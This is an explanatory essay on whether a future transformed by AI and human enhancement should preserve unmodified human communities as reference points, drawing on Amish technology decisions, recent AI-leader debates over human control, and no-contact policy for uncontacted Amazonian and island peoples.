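# Should a transformed future keep communities of unmodified humans as a reference point?

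## What is being proposed, and why does the question arise now?

The proposal to keep communities of unmodified humans as a reference point concerns how a society should treat people who decline advanced AI and human enhancement when most others accept them. Human enhancement means drugs, implants or genetic alterations that raise human abilities above their ordinary range. A familiar question is how far the majority has to tolerate people who refuse such changes. The proposal is based on the further claim that the majority has its own reasons to want them there.

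Suppose some decades from now, nearly everyone in a country consults an AI system before any major decision, such as whether to marry, which operation to have, or how to vote on a new dam. Many also have implants that sharpen memory and attention. One valley of a few thousand people does without both. Its residents make these decisions by talking to relatives, a doctor and one another, and they sometimes decide badly. A few die each year of illnesses that a clinic outside the valley would have caught. People outside could press the valley to join them, leave it alone, or conclude that it is worth something to everybody and spend money to keep it going. The proposal is that they spend the money, for their own sake.

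The country in this example is in a *transformed future*, where advanced AI, human enhancement or both have changed how most people live, think and decide. The valley's residents are *unmodified*, meaning that they have not enhanced their bodies or minds and do not rely on advanced AI to think and decide. They form an *opt-out community*, a group that refuses some or all of the transformation and lives by its own rules. The transformed majority is the *surrounding society*. The valley becomes a *reference point* only if people keep it so that they can compare change elsewhere with it, judge that change by it, or use it to help reverse that change.

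### How unmodified is unmodified?

Almost nobody alive today is completely unmodified. A vaccine changes the immune system, often for life. Learning to read changes the brain and lets people keep on paper what they would otherwise have to remember. People rely on phones to find their way and remember appointments. A chatbot can draft a difficult letter or compare two job offers, and a future implant might do the same from inside the skull.

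These examples differ both in how much they alter the body and in how much of a person's decision-making they take over. Because one can be large when the other is small, the examples can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to drastic. The chatbot doesn't alter the body at all, yet it can make most of the decisions for someone who consults it about everything, whereas the vaccine alters the body but makes no decisions for the person.

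A community can be unmodified in one respect and heavily modified in another, and which respect matters depends on what outsiders hope to learn. To learn what AI advice has done to marriages, they need people who marry without it, and it doesn't matter whether those people had measles shots.

Products of AI are harder to classify. If the valley's doctor prescribes a cancer drug that an AI system designed, no resident has handed over a decision, and the patient is still unmodified by the definition above. But the valley's cancer death rate no longer shows how people fare without AI.

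### Three claims that tend to run together

People who speak up for opt-out communities may be making any of three claims:

1. People may opt out.
2. Others must not stop them.
3. The surrounding society should actively keep such communities going, because it benefits.

One claim is that people may opt out, so a woman who declines an implant does nothing wrong. A second is that others must not stop them, which mostly means refraining from things such as making implants compulsory or closing the valley's school by law. A third is that others should actively keep such communities going, and only this claim makes the valley a reference point. Keeping them going might mean holding land in trust, paying for a hospital that works without AI, or buying the valley's crops above the market price.

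The difference becomes clear if the valley's young people move to the city one by one, under no pressure, and after fifty years the houses are vacant. People who believed only in a right to opt out without interference would not object, but those who wanted a reference point would have lost it and would think the surrounding society should have acted sooner.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws much the same line in its account of liberal pluralism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking people do.) Liberal pluralists want many ways of life to coexist, with nobody imposing theirs on others. They are committed, in the essay's words, "to anti-domination, not to diversity for its own sake". They would not object if everyone freely converged on one way of life, but they would if competitive pressure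 had in effect forced people out of the alternatives.

That exception leaves a wide grey area. If young people leave a valley because nobody will buy what they grow, they have not left quite freely. A liberal pluralist and someone who wants a reference point might support the same subsidy for different reasons, but they would disagree about when it may stop. The liberal pluralist can end it once residents have a real choice between staying and leaving, while the person who wants a reference point has to continue it for as long as the valley is useful as one, whatever its residents would otherwise do.

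### What a reference point is supposed to provide, and the objections

The first of three benefits supporters can point to is *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open when the alternative cannot be undone. If enhancement or reliance on AI turned out to be a mistake, people who still farm, teach, heal and govern without them could help everyone else return to doing so.

A *control group* is a group that researchers leave untreated so they can see a treatment's effects by comparison. If everyone takes AI advice, it is hard to tell whether the advice or some other change in the same years caused a rise in loneliness. The valley would provide a comparison.

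The remaining benefit is moral judgement, which depends on the idea of *value drift*. This is a gradual change in a society's values that its earlier members would not have endorsed. People in such a society may not notice the drift because the standards they judge by have changed too. The judgement of people who remained unmodified might then count as evidence.

One of the three objections to these arguments is paternalism, which means deciding for other people what is good for them. Officials who keep AI medicine out of the valley to preserve its character would be making that decision for every patient there.

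The charge of coercion is based on two facts. The children never chose to live in the valley, and a society that benefits from the community has a motive to make leaving hard. The usual safeguard is an *exit right*, a member's effective freedom to leave, including the means to live outside. But everyone who uses it makes the community smaller.

The worry about stagnation is that a community that must stay the same to be useful cannot correct its own mistakes. If it does correct them, it stops being the fixed reference point its supporters wanted.

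The objections about paternalism and stagnation apply mainly to the claim that the surrounding society should keep the valley going. People who merely refrain from interfering make no decisions for the residents and do not need them to stay the same. The objection about coercion applies to all three claims, because parents refusing AI medicine for a sick child is a problem even if no outsider benefits from the refusal.

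### Why the question is live in late 2026

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, brought the idea of opting out to a wide audience in an interview with Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. The episode came out on October 22, according to Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨：AI是有史以来最危险的技术* (2026), a Chinese translation of long extracts. In Harding's report on the interview for the American news site The Daily Wire, Gates expects robots to build houses, grow food and do surgery, until most goods and services no longer need human labour. People would then have "real choices". Gates's example was the Amish, Christian communities in North America whose shared rules restrict technology, though some members already use AI. "A lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier," Gates said, because of what people get from helping each other or coming up with unique ideas.

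Gates's remark is a forecast about what people will choose. Gates gave reasons people might have for opting out, but did not imply that everyone else would benefit from having them nearby. If many people did opt out, unmodified communities would probably survive and serve as a reference point without anyone's help. The case for deliberately preserving them arises if few people opt out, or if many do at first but their grandchildren change their minds.

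The refusal Gates had in mind is also partial. TMZ's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that people would use AI for certain things but leave childcare, cooking, art and sports to humans, even where machines could do them better. A town like that could be a reference point for childcare, but not for medical decisions if its people consulted an AI about them.

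Gates's economic forecast makes opting out look harder than the remark suggests. A small community that refuses technology today can still sell food, furniture and labour to its neighbours. If robots supply all three more cheaply, the valley has little to sell but must still pay taxes and cover the cost of land and whatever medicine it accepts. Leaving the community alone might then mean letting it fail, while actively keeping it would cost money.

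A slowdown for everybody would make the question less pressing. Huxiu reports that Gates told Decoder he would support one if a workable international agreement could ensure that all countries slowed together, but that he had seen no feasible proposal. If that is right, the only refusal possible for now is by some people rather than by everyone.

A month later, AI leaders argued publicly about how many decisions people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn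 decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that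 the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused rival executives of adopting phrases about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Castro suspects that the executives are closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests, which seems fair, since they all say publicly that they want humans to stay in control.

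The argument in this dispute that matters most for opt-out communities comes from those who favour handing decisions over to AI. As Mills describes their view, people who insist on staying in control would be acting unreasonably, and perhaps wrongly, once AI has proved better than humans at tasks such as curing disease and averting disasters. They say, for example, that when statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive far less, if at all.

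Applied to the valley, the argument uncomfortably gives well-meaning outsiders a reason to override the residents, especially where children are concerned. But it also relies on statistics about self-driving cars, which are informative because humans still drive on the same roads in the same years. Once people stop driving, the systems can only be compared with old records, from a time when the roads, cars and traffic were different. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has some reason to want a few people to keep driving, at least while the systems keep changing.

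A society can keep every vote and every court and still reach a transformed future one task at a time, so Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is less reassuring than it may seem. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that within five to twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science any more. The valley would be of limited help, because its residents would understand their own affairs but would understand the outside world's finances no better than anyone else. They could show that life outside had become better or worse than theirs, but they couldn't explain why.

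Enhancement enters the dispute indirectly, through concern about AI. Mills writes that Elon Musk recently repeated a long-held view that humans will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligent AI arrives. Musk has backed technology that connects the brain to computers so that people keep some advantage. If many people adopted it, the wish to stay in control of AI would produce a modified majority.

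### Where the arguments come from

Little appears to have been written on whether a transformed majority should keep unmodified communities for its own benefit. The idea tends to come up as an aside or as part of a larger scheme, such as the proposal to set aside an entire galaxy without AI. *Mapping Positive Visions* sorts hopeful accounts of the future into five clusters. None centers on a reference community, but three come close. Liberal pluralism includes exit rights. The argument for what the essay calls waypoint futures is that nobody yet knows enough to make permanent choices about values, so options should be kept open. "Cosmic bargains" would give humanity a limited share of the universe in which to flourish, under a deal with its AI successors.

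The rest has to come from older fields that studied other cases. Economists developed the concept of option value for decisions such as whether to flood a canyon, and the logic of control groups comes from experimental science. Moral philosophers have asked when other people's disagreement should make us less confident in our own views. Political philosophers have argued for decades over how far a liberal state may let a religious minority raise its children in its own way, and sociologists have studied the Amish closely.

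In anthropology and law, a *no-contact policy* is a state's rule that nobody may approach isolated peoples unless those peoples seek contact. The literature on these policies is also relevant to the *guarantor*, whoever protects an opt-out community's boundary and resources. In a transformed future, the guarantor could be a state, a treaty body or an AI system. If it were an AI system, the community would depend for its survival on the technology it had refused.

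## What do the Amish show about refusing technology selectively?

The Amish were Gates's example of people who might choose to live away from the technological frontier. Few groups have refused so much technology for so long while living near people who refused almost none. Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity?* (2026), a blog post attacking them for inconsistency, puts their number at roughly 411,000 across North America, most of them in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. They refuse particular technologies, not technology as such, and their choices differ between congregations.

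### How a church district decides

Each Amish church district, a local congregation led by a bishop, ministers and a deacon, makes its own decisions about technology. Its *Ordnung* (German for "order") is a set of rules on dress, leisure, media and technology that members mostly learn by practice and word of mouth. According to Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, the traditional Old Order districts forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, to draw electricity from public lines, to attend high school or to join the military.

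A new device usually enters an Amish community through one member. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, gave Quartz the example of a man who gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. The neighbours may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. Other members ask permission before trying a device. In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes a bishop who lets an enthusiast try a gadget on condition that he gives it up if the church decides against it. As Kelly heard the story, the first Amish to ask for mobile phones were two ministers who also worked as contractors. The bishops suggested that they keep the phones in their hired drivers' vans, and the community watched what happened.

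One minister, quoted by Peaceful Societies, says the Amish try to find out how new things "will affect us as a people, as a community". After a trial period, the elders ruled against credit cards because some farmers had run up debts and their families had to help them out. The Amish had rejected cars much earlier because drivers went shopping or sightseeing in other towns on Sundays instead of visiting friends and the sick. Riding in someone else's car is acceptable, because a person who has to arrange a lift each time doesn't travel far.

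Twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services, members affirm the Ordnung. In Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*, an Amish man from northern Indiana explains that the bishop goes through it from memory, with help from the ministers and deacon, and that these men settle any disputes. In other accounts, ordinary members have more power. Wetmore describes a vote, and according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, all adult men and women vote, and two objections are enough to keep a rule unchanged. The Wikipedia copy is weak evidence for such an exact number, and districts probably differ.

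Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung. Someone who breaks that promise faces church discipline and eventually excommunication, after which other members shun them.

The church can also withdraw permission. A reader of Amish America whose son knew the Amish church at Belle Center, Ohio, reports that it once let families use small lawn tractors to pull trailers. The church then became alarmed at how many were on the road, and the families had to sell them. It also banned a kind of spinner for the home and later allowed it. Kelly thinks outsiders would find giving up a technology as a group the hardest part to copy, because they are good at trying things but give them up only as individuals.

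Amish communities sometimes cannot agree on whether to accept a technology. In *Amish Workarounds*, Lindsay Ems (2014) recounts a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members favoured them, but some church leaders did not. The community ousted one conservative bishop, and a small group left for southern Michigan to live without the refrigerators.

Disputes of this kind have left districts with very different rules. Some insist on open buggies, so that teenagers have no private place to fool around. Others allow tractors if the wheels are steel, which keeps anyone from driving them on the road like a car. Wetmore says a community that accepts the television or the automobile is no longer Amish, though Kelly reports that some groups allow cars painted entirely black.

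### The black-box phone

Ems, a media scholar, spent three years studying Amish settlements in Indiana. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes in detail one compromise from that fieldwork. About 100 construction crews left one settlement each day and needed to make calls from the road. Many people already had mobile phones, and several ministers wanted this to stop. The ministers feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would bring pornography.

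The answer was a landline telephone wired to a black box that connects it to the mobile network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and the version Ems saw sat in a plywood case. It can't send texts or reach the internet. It is too bulky to carry, the crew shares it, and everyone nearby hears the conversation. The crews could do business from the road, and the ministers hoped that nobody would need their own phone.

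That hope looks optimistic. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones despite their church's rule against them. One minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account said that how a person uses a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems sees this as freedom to adapt tools to Amish values. The historian David Weaver-Zercher, reviewing Ems's book in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, compares it to saying that a son respects his father's values because he "only violates my rules when I'm not looking". He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but rarely stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep their use limited or out of the way. Smartphones are also easier to hide from neighbours than cars are.

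Weaver-Zercher's reading seems more likely, partly because the people Ems talked to have the strongest reasons to want exceptions and to describe them favorably. In *Virtually Amish*, a review of the same book, Steven Nolt (2023) reports that they were thirty-five businesspeople, many of them also church leaders.

Some compromises also lead communities to the technology they were meant to keep out. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite (a closely related church), has sold a "plain computer" for two decades. It has a word processor, spreadsheets and accounting software but no internet, games or music. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, he says some communities banned it as too close to the computer world. More often, he says, communities adopted it, became dissatisfied when he wouldn't add programs, built their own machines and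 "eventually drifted into the internet world". He expects a "big split" over smartphones among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

In May 2026, New York magazine's site Intelligencer published Erik German's account of AI use in Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. In the opening, which QOSHE reposted as *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the Wengerd family teases the father, Daniel, about a Valentine's note he had written to his wife with ChatGPT. She had noticed that it didn't sound like him.

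Daniel Wengerd, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and a religiously filtered internet. The church's married members still own no cars or televisions, and their houses are not connected to the electrical grid. About 2,600 Amish churches make such decisions separately, and German describes the Wengerds as "one clan of early adopters".

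The Amish who use ChatGPT use it mostly for business, such as writing emails and drafting contracts. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication firm employs about 30 people and does some state and federal work, started testing it soon after it came out. He told German that if he had to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Maggie Harrison Dupré adds in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that nobody German spoke with uses a smartphone and that they go online almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, sees this as protection because he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. When he goes home, he rides a horse or feeds chickens.

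His brother Lewis got access another way. A concrete contractor he works for had asked him to research an excavating machine, and he had no computer at hand. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that he used his flip phone to call a number that connects callers to ChatGPT's voice. His church had banned smartphones but allowed flip phones.

Ems anticipated this kind of problem in 2014. The Amish procedure limits the physical device, which works well for a machine that does one thing, but Ems thought it might need revision once machines could do many. A chatbot makes the problem worse because it isn't tied to any particular device. A district could forbid its members to consult one, but neighbours who can see a car in a barn can't see what is said on a phone call.

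Few Amish have gone this far. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that under 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. Amish America calculates that this is at most a couple of thousand people in a settlement of around 40,000. This is one person's estimate, and it may miss teenagers, who often have easier access to smartphones than their parents.

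The Amish judge a device by what it does to family and church, so a chatbot used at work for invoices might do less harm than a television in the living room. Ethics Alarms calls it hypocrisy to accept AI while rejecting television, cars and ordinary electricity, which would be right if the Amish objected to modern things for being modern. Daniel Wengerd makes much the same point in his own defence: "We're not just opening the door to anything." The Valentine's note is harder to defend this way, because a husband's letter to his wife is part of the kind of tie the rules exist to protect.

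The Amish, the best-known opt-out community, are therefore already partly inside the AI economy. Most of them have probably never used a chatbot, but some work for firms that have used one to check contracts. The Ordnung is meant to protect members' ties to one another, not to keep them unmodified, and the people who set its rules accepted genetically modified corn and modern hospitals without much trouble. If the Amish make most of their decisions without AI in 2040, that will be a side effect of rules made for another purpose.

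### Who is whose experiment?

Wetmore noticed that the Amish observe the society around them, whereas the reference-point proposal has the transformed majority observing the people who refused. He told Quartz that "the Amish use us as an experiment," watching what a new technology does to their neighbours before deciding whether they want it. When he asked one man why the Amish don't drive cars, the man answered, "Look what they did to your society," and asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, which he didn't.

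On this view, the Amish benefit from the results of risks the majority takes. Wetmore says this is true in medicine too, since the Amish will use the latest cancer treatments even though developing them was never their aim.

Selective refusal works only if the Amish can wait to see how a technology affects other people. Kelly has the impression that they adopt what they accept about fifty years after everyone else, and the man from northern Indiana puts the gap at ten to thirty years. By then the drawbacks are clear. Ian Wengerd started using ChatGPT almost as soon as his competitors did, before he could see how it had worked out for his neighbors. If competition forces a community to adopt a tool within months, the community is testing the tool along with everyone else.

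The waiting also limits a community's usefulness to outsiders as a reference point. A community that watches a technology and then adopts it follows its surroundings after a delay in some respects, and in those respects it is useful for comparison only while the delay lasts.

### Amistics

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), people who spend five thousand years rebuilding civilisation after a catastrophe use the word *Amistics* for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt. In Stephenson's telling, every culture makes such choices, but often without noticing. The term is named after the Amish, who stand out because they make these choices consciously.

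Brian Boyd wants the same awareness for AI. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, he starts by asking who "we" are when people say that we must decide how to use AI. AI companies speak for all of humanity, and their critics speak for people the companies have wronged. Boyd thinks neither can tell a family or congregation what to do with a chatbot, because that depends on what its members think a good life is. So a community should first settle what it wants, then ask which uses of AI would serve that, and give up the rest.

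Boyd worries mainly about who sets the options. He discusses a research project, partly funded by OpenAI, that asked 500 people which values should guide ChatGPT's answers and combined their votes. In one test, a parent says their son hates his Ritalin and is bored at school. The chatbot suggests talking to the doctor and asking the boy what a good day at school would look like. Boyd, as a fellow father, might have said that the school was the problem and the parent should take the boy out. He doubts that a company serving everybody would let its chatbot give that advice. He proposes several AI systems, each trained in one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, and a chatbot that declines certain moral questions until the user specifies a tradition.

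Boyd admits that most people don't belong to anything as cohesive as a church district. A parent who wants to keep a child off chatbots can set a rule at home, but has no twice-yearly meeting where the other parents agree to it.

Amistics also supports keeping a reference point less than its name suggests, because it defends a community's freedom to choose, including to adopt AI. A community that used Boyd's Orthodox Jewish AI would be adopting the technology thoughtfully, but it could no longer serve as a comparison.

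### What the Amish need from outside

Amish self-reliance has always depended on much outside help, most of which the Amish have to pay for. In the part of northern Indiana that Ems studied, recreational vehicle manufacturing and tourism had replaced farming as the main source of income. One man Ems interviewed repaired motors for these vehicles and got all his work through local dealers. Another co-owned a shop selling clothing, souvenirs and fabrics. Even the farms rely on outside buyers who are willing to be flexible. When American milk rules in the 1960s and 1970s required chilling and daily collection, some communities switched to making cheese. Others built refrigeration that ran off the grid and persuaded local wholesalers to arrange Saturday pickups so that nobody had to work on Sunday.

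If human labour lost its market value, the Amish would lose these customers first. A wholesaler who can buy cheaper milk from an automated dairy has no reason to schedule its trucks around the Sabbath. The Amish would also lose customers for metal parts, motor repairs and building work. Tourism might survive, along with furniture that people buy because Amish hands made it, and Gates expects people to keep some activities human by preference. But that trade seems unlikely to support 400,000 people, even if they grew all their own food.

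Hospitals would survive and probably get better. But the Amish would still have to pay for them, and might be unable to find one that didn't use AI in diagnosis.

Roads would presumably survive too, since everyone else would still need them, but there might no longer be people to drive the Amish along them. Amish business owners also rely on trusted outsiders to do their online banking, file their taxes and build their websites. One of them told Ems that this helps him behave, because it is harder to misuse a technology that somebody else has to operate. A driverless taxi would fit the rule against owning cars, and an AI agent could do the banking. Both would be available at any hour, and using them would not involve a neighbour who might disapprove.

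Courts and defence depend least on the value of Amish labour. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade, didn't depend on the market value of what the Amish produce. Courts also rule against the Amish. Pennsylvania judges ordered one family to connect to a sewer through an electric pump, as reported in ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump*. If such rulings became common, the Amish could do little about them by voting. Research by Nolt and a colleague, summarised in WHP 580's *Measuring the Amish Vote in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 2024* (2026), found fewer Amish votes and lower turnout in 2024 than in 2020, despite talk that the Amish might swing the state.

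The Amish don't serve in the military, so they depend on other people's children to defend them, though some serve in local volunteer fire companies. Automated armed forces would reduce the burden their refusal to fight places on others, and this is the one form of dependence that might become easier to justify.

That leaves income as the main problem, and a government could solve it with a payment. The payment might even strengthen the Ordnung, because people who no longer had to compete could refuse more technology. Ian Wengerd took up ChatGPT to keep his firm open, and Hoover sells computers because it is getting harder to make a living without some connection. But the Amish also value the work itself. Wetmore explains in CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* that church members want Amish-owned businesses so that nobody has to travel far to work among strangers who don't keep the same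 holidays. A payment would replace the wages, but nobody would need to buy what the workshops made.

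## What does policy toward uncontacted peoples show about protection from outside?

Unlike the Amish, the peoples who live in isolation in the Amazon and on a few Asian islands do not go to court, vote or explain themselves to reporters, and they do not need customers, hospitals or hired drivers. They mainly need outsiders to keep off their land, which governments have found surprisingly hard to ensure.

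### Who lives in isolation, and why

The United Nations defines uncontacted peoples as Indigenous peoples, or parts of them, who have no regular contact with the majority population and tend to shun outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (October 2025), the broadest survey of them, reports at least 196 peoples and groups in 10 countries. About 95 percent of the groups live in the Amazon, and Brazil has 124. The largest, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members, while some others have only a few survivors.

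Being uncontacted is a matter of degree, like being unmodified. Uncontacted peoples know that outsiders exist. Most have metal tools, which they have traded for, taken from villages or found washed up on shore. Some shout warnings from a distance or raid nearby settlements.

Many groups seem to have chosen isolation after earlier violence, and some Brazilian anthropologists would rather call them "refugees in their own land" than isolated. Rubber barons enslaved and killed thousands of people in the western Amazon in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Survival thinks many isolated groups there descend from people who escaped. Survivors have described more recent attacks. Karapiru Awá told Survival that outsiders killed most of his family in about 1977, after a huge iron deposit found near Awá land had drawn settlers in. They shot him in the back, and he spent a decade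 alone in the forest, walking more than 400 miles, before he met a farmer and went home with him.

Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, thinks every isolated group stays that way out of fear, not because its members enjoy having no contact with anyone else. If Hill is right, their hiding is weak evidence of what they would choose if they were safe. But the fear is well founded, so anyone who wants to offer them a freer choice would first have to stop the violence against them.

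### How good is the count?

Survival, a campaign group founded in response to reports of mass killings in Brazil in the 1960s, uses the proceeds from the report to fund its work. Its researchers include a people in their count when they judge the evidence for it credible. This evidence may be footprints, gardens, abandoned shelters, aerial photographs or sightings by Indigenous neighbours. In 2000 Survival counted at least 70 peoples. The increase since then largely reflects better documentation, so it doesn't mean more people live in isolation now.

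The total also mixes different units. The Sentinelese, a whole people, count as one, and so does each uncontacted group among the 45,000 Yanomami. The 10 countries include West Papua, which Indonesia governs. Survival's country figures add up to 199, presumably because some groups move across borders and appear twice. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, is more cautious. It has listed 114 reports of isolated groups but confirmed only about 28.

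People who want the land of uncontacted peoples have a reason to deny that those peoples exist, just as campaigners have a reason to give high estimates of their numbers. In 2007 Alan García, then president of Peru, said that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the uncontacted Amazon native. Survival International reports that Brazilian officials under President Jair Bolsonaro conspired to suppress evidence of one group in order to open its territory to cattle ranching.

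According to Survival, almost half the groups, more than 90, could be wiped out within ten years if nobody stops the current threats. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of all groups, mining more than 40 percent and drug traffickers more than 30 percent. The ten-year figure is much less certain than the count of groups because it is a judgement about what would happen without intervention. It would be hard to verify even afterwards, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a group has died out or moved.

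### From contact to no contact

Before 1987, the Brazilian government sent teams to find isolated peoples and persuade them to accept contact. Bina Matis, whose people went through this, told Survival that a plane first dropped machetes, axes and blankets. Later, FUNAI officials came up the trail and hung up knives and pans. Eventually the Matis went down to the officials' camp, where they caught pneumonia and other illnesses. Many died, and the Matis no longer have shamans.

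Influenza and measles can kill a large part of a group that has never been exposed to them. Nearly everyone falls ill at once, so few people are well enough to find food or carry water. Survival says disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The toll varies, and it reports that more than half of Peru's Nahua died after their land was opened to oil exploration. Good intentions did not prevent such losses among the Panará. When a highway was about to cross their land, the Villas-Bôas brothers, who had long campaigned for Indigenous land, led the mission that contacted them in 1973. Two years later, only 79 of several hundred Panará were left.

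Some of the people who made these contacts later regretted them. Antonio Cotrim of FUNAI said in 1972, "What we are really doing is a crime." Brazilian experts at a 1987 meeting described contact teams as "the spearhead of a complex, cold and determined society". FUNAI reversed its policy that year, and Sydney Possuelo, one of its most experienced field agents, led the new department for isolated peoples. Under the no-contact policy that followed, the agency protects their land and initiates contact only in emergencies.

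Protection usually begins when neighbours report signs of a group. FUNAI teams then search the forest for traces and use aircraft and satellites to find houses and gardens without approaching. The agency can temporarily bar outsiders while it works out the territory's extent, and the process of full recognition ends with placing markers on the ground. Field posts and patrols are supposed to keep intruders out. In 1998, Massaco became the first territory Brazil fully recognised solely for an uncontacted people whom outsiders had not yet seen.

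Recognition of Indigenous land can take decades. FUNAI agents spent 60 days in June and July 2026 marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the Kawahiva, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). By Survival's count, 88 of Brazil's 124 groups live on land with at least some recognition as Indigenous territory, and the other 36 live on land with none.

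For uncontacted peoples, not interfering with a community is almost the same as paying to keep it going. If the government just withdrew its own officials, loggers and miners would move in. Leaving people alone therefore requires aircraft, field posts and staff who may have to live in the forest for months.

Nobody can take a census of isolated peoples, so changes in their numbers since 1987 are only partly known. In December 2024, The Guardian reported FUNAI evidence suggesting that the population at Massaco had at least doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250. Other groups were probably too small to recover by the time anyone protected them. The last member of one people in Rondônia, known to outsiders as the Man of the Hole, refused contact for a quarter of a century and died in 2022 on land FUNAI had guarded for him. In West Papua, where the Indonesian military controls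 access, Survival now finds credible evidence of at least two uncontacted peoples and possibly ten, compared with estimates of 40 or more around 2000. Massaco fits Survival's claim that isolated peoples thrive when outsiders stay away, but there are too few cases like it to establish a general trend.

India has a simpler rule for North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal. Under a 1956 regulation protecting the Andaman and Nicobar tribes, outsiders may not go within five nautical miles of the island, and the authorities patrol the water around it. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, Indian officials visited on and off with coconuts and other gifts. On one visit in 1974, they left a doll and a live pig on the shore. The Sentinelese speared both, and one of their arrows hit a filmmaker in the thigh. India has since stopped these visits and now watches from a distance.

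The rule has not kept everyone away. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two men who had been fishing illegally, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau. Police arrested a would-be social media influencer who landed briefly in 2025. But these were individual trespassers with no industry backing them. On Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, most of the Shompen people also reject contact, yet the Indian government plans a huge port and other development there. India seems much better at protecting isolation where few people want the land.

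### The case for controlled contact

In June 2015, Hill and Robert Walker, an anthropologist at the University of Missouri, argued in an editorial in Science that governments should initiate contact under controlled conditions. They argued that small isolated populations are not viable in the long run. One epidemic, a raid or a run of unlucky deaths can wipe them out, and people in a tiny group may have nobody to marry except close relatives. They added that governments can't keep every logger and trafficker out, so contact will probably happen anyway. Accidental contact is the most dangerous kind, while planned contact, with interpreters and doctors who stay for more than a year, could be reasonably safe.

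Survival replied that the anthropologists Walker and Hill were playing into the hands of those who wanted to open the Amazon to extraction. Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru wrote in an open letter that the real threats were "genocidal violence, the invasion of their lands and theft of their natural resources", together with racist attitudes. In their view, outsiders have caused the danger, so governments should remove the outsiders. Walker and Hill accept that outsiders are dangerous but doubt that governments will remove them.

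The medical part of Walker and Hill's argument has held up fairly well. With Lisa Sattenspiel, they collected records of 117 epidemics among 59 Amazonian societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell over the period and as societies spent longer in peaceful contact. In 2014, a few people from an isolated group approached a village in the Brazilian state of Acre and caught a respiratory infection. A health team treated them, and FUNAI reported no deaths. In 2019, FUNAI itself contacted 34 Korubo in the Javari Valley because it feared fighting with a neighbouring people. It again reported no deaths.

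These groups were small and received unusual attention, and an expedition can go well even if health care later fails. Aruká Juma was the last man of a people whom gunmen had nearly wiped out in 1964. He and Karapiru Awá both died of COVID-19 in 2021, decades after contact. Both were old, and the virus killed old people everywhere, so their deaths are weak evidence of lasting vulnerability.

The evidence on whether isolated groups can last is mixed. The growth at Massaco suggests that isolation doesn't doom a people, at least over a few decades. The Man of the Hole is an example of what Walker and Hill feared, but contact could not have restored his people either, unless it had led him to relatives elsewhere.

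Walker and Hill were right to be pessimistic about enforcement, but their proposal, planned contact, also needs a competent state. A government that can't keep loggers off a river will struggle to provide doctors there for more than a year, and once officials have made contact, the group can't get its isolation back. Planned contact therefore makes sense as an emergency measure when a dangerous encounter is close, which is how Brazil used it with the Korubo, but the evidence doesn't support making it the general policy.

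### Consent without asking

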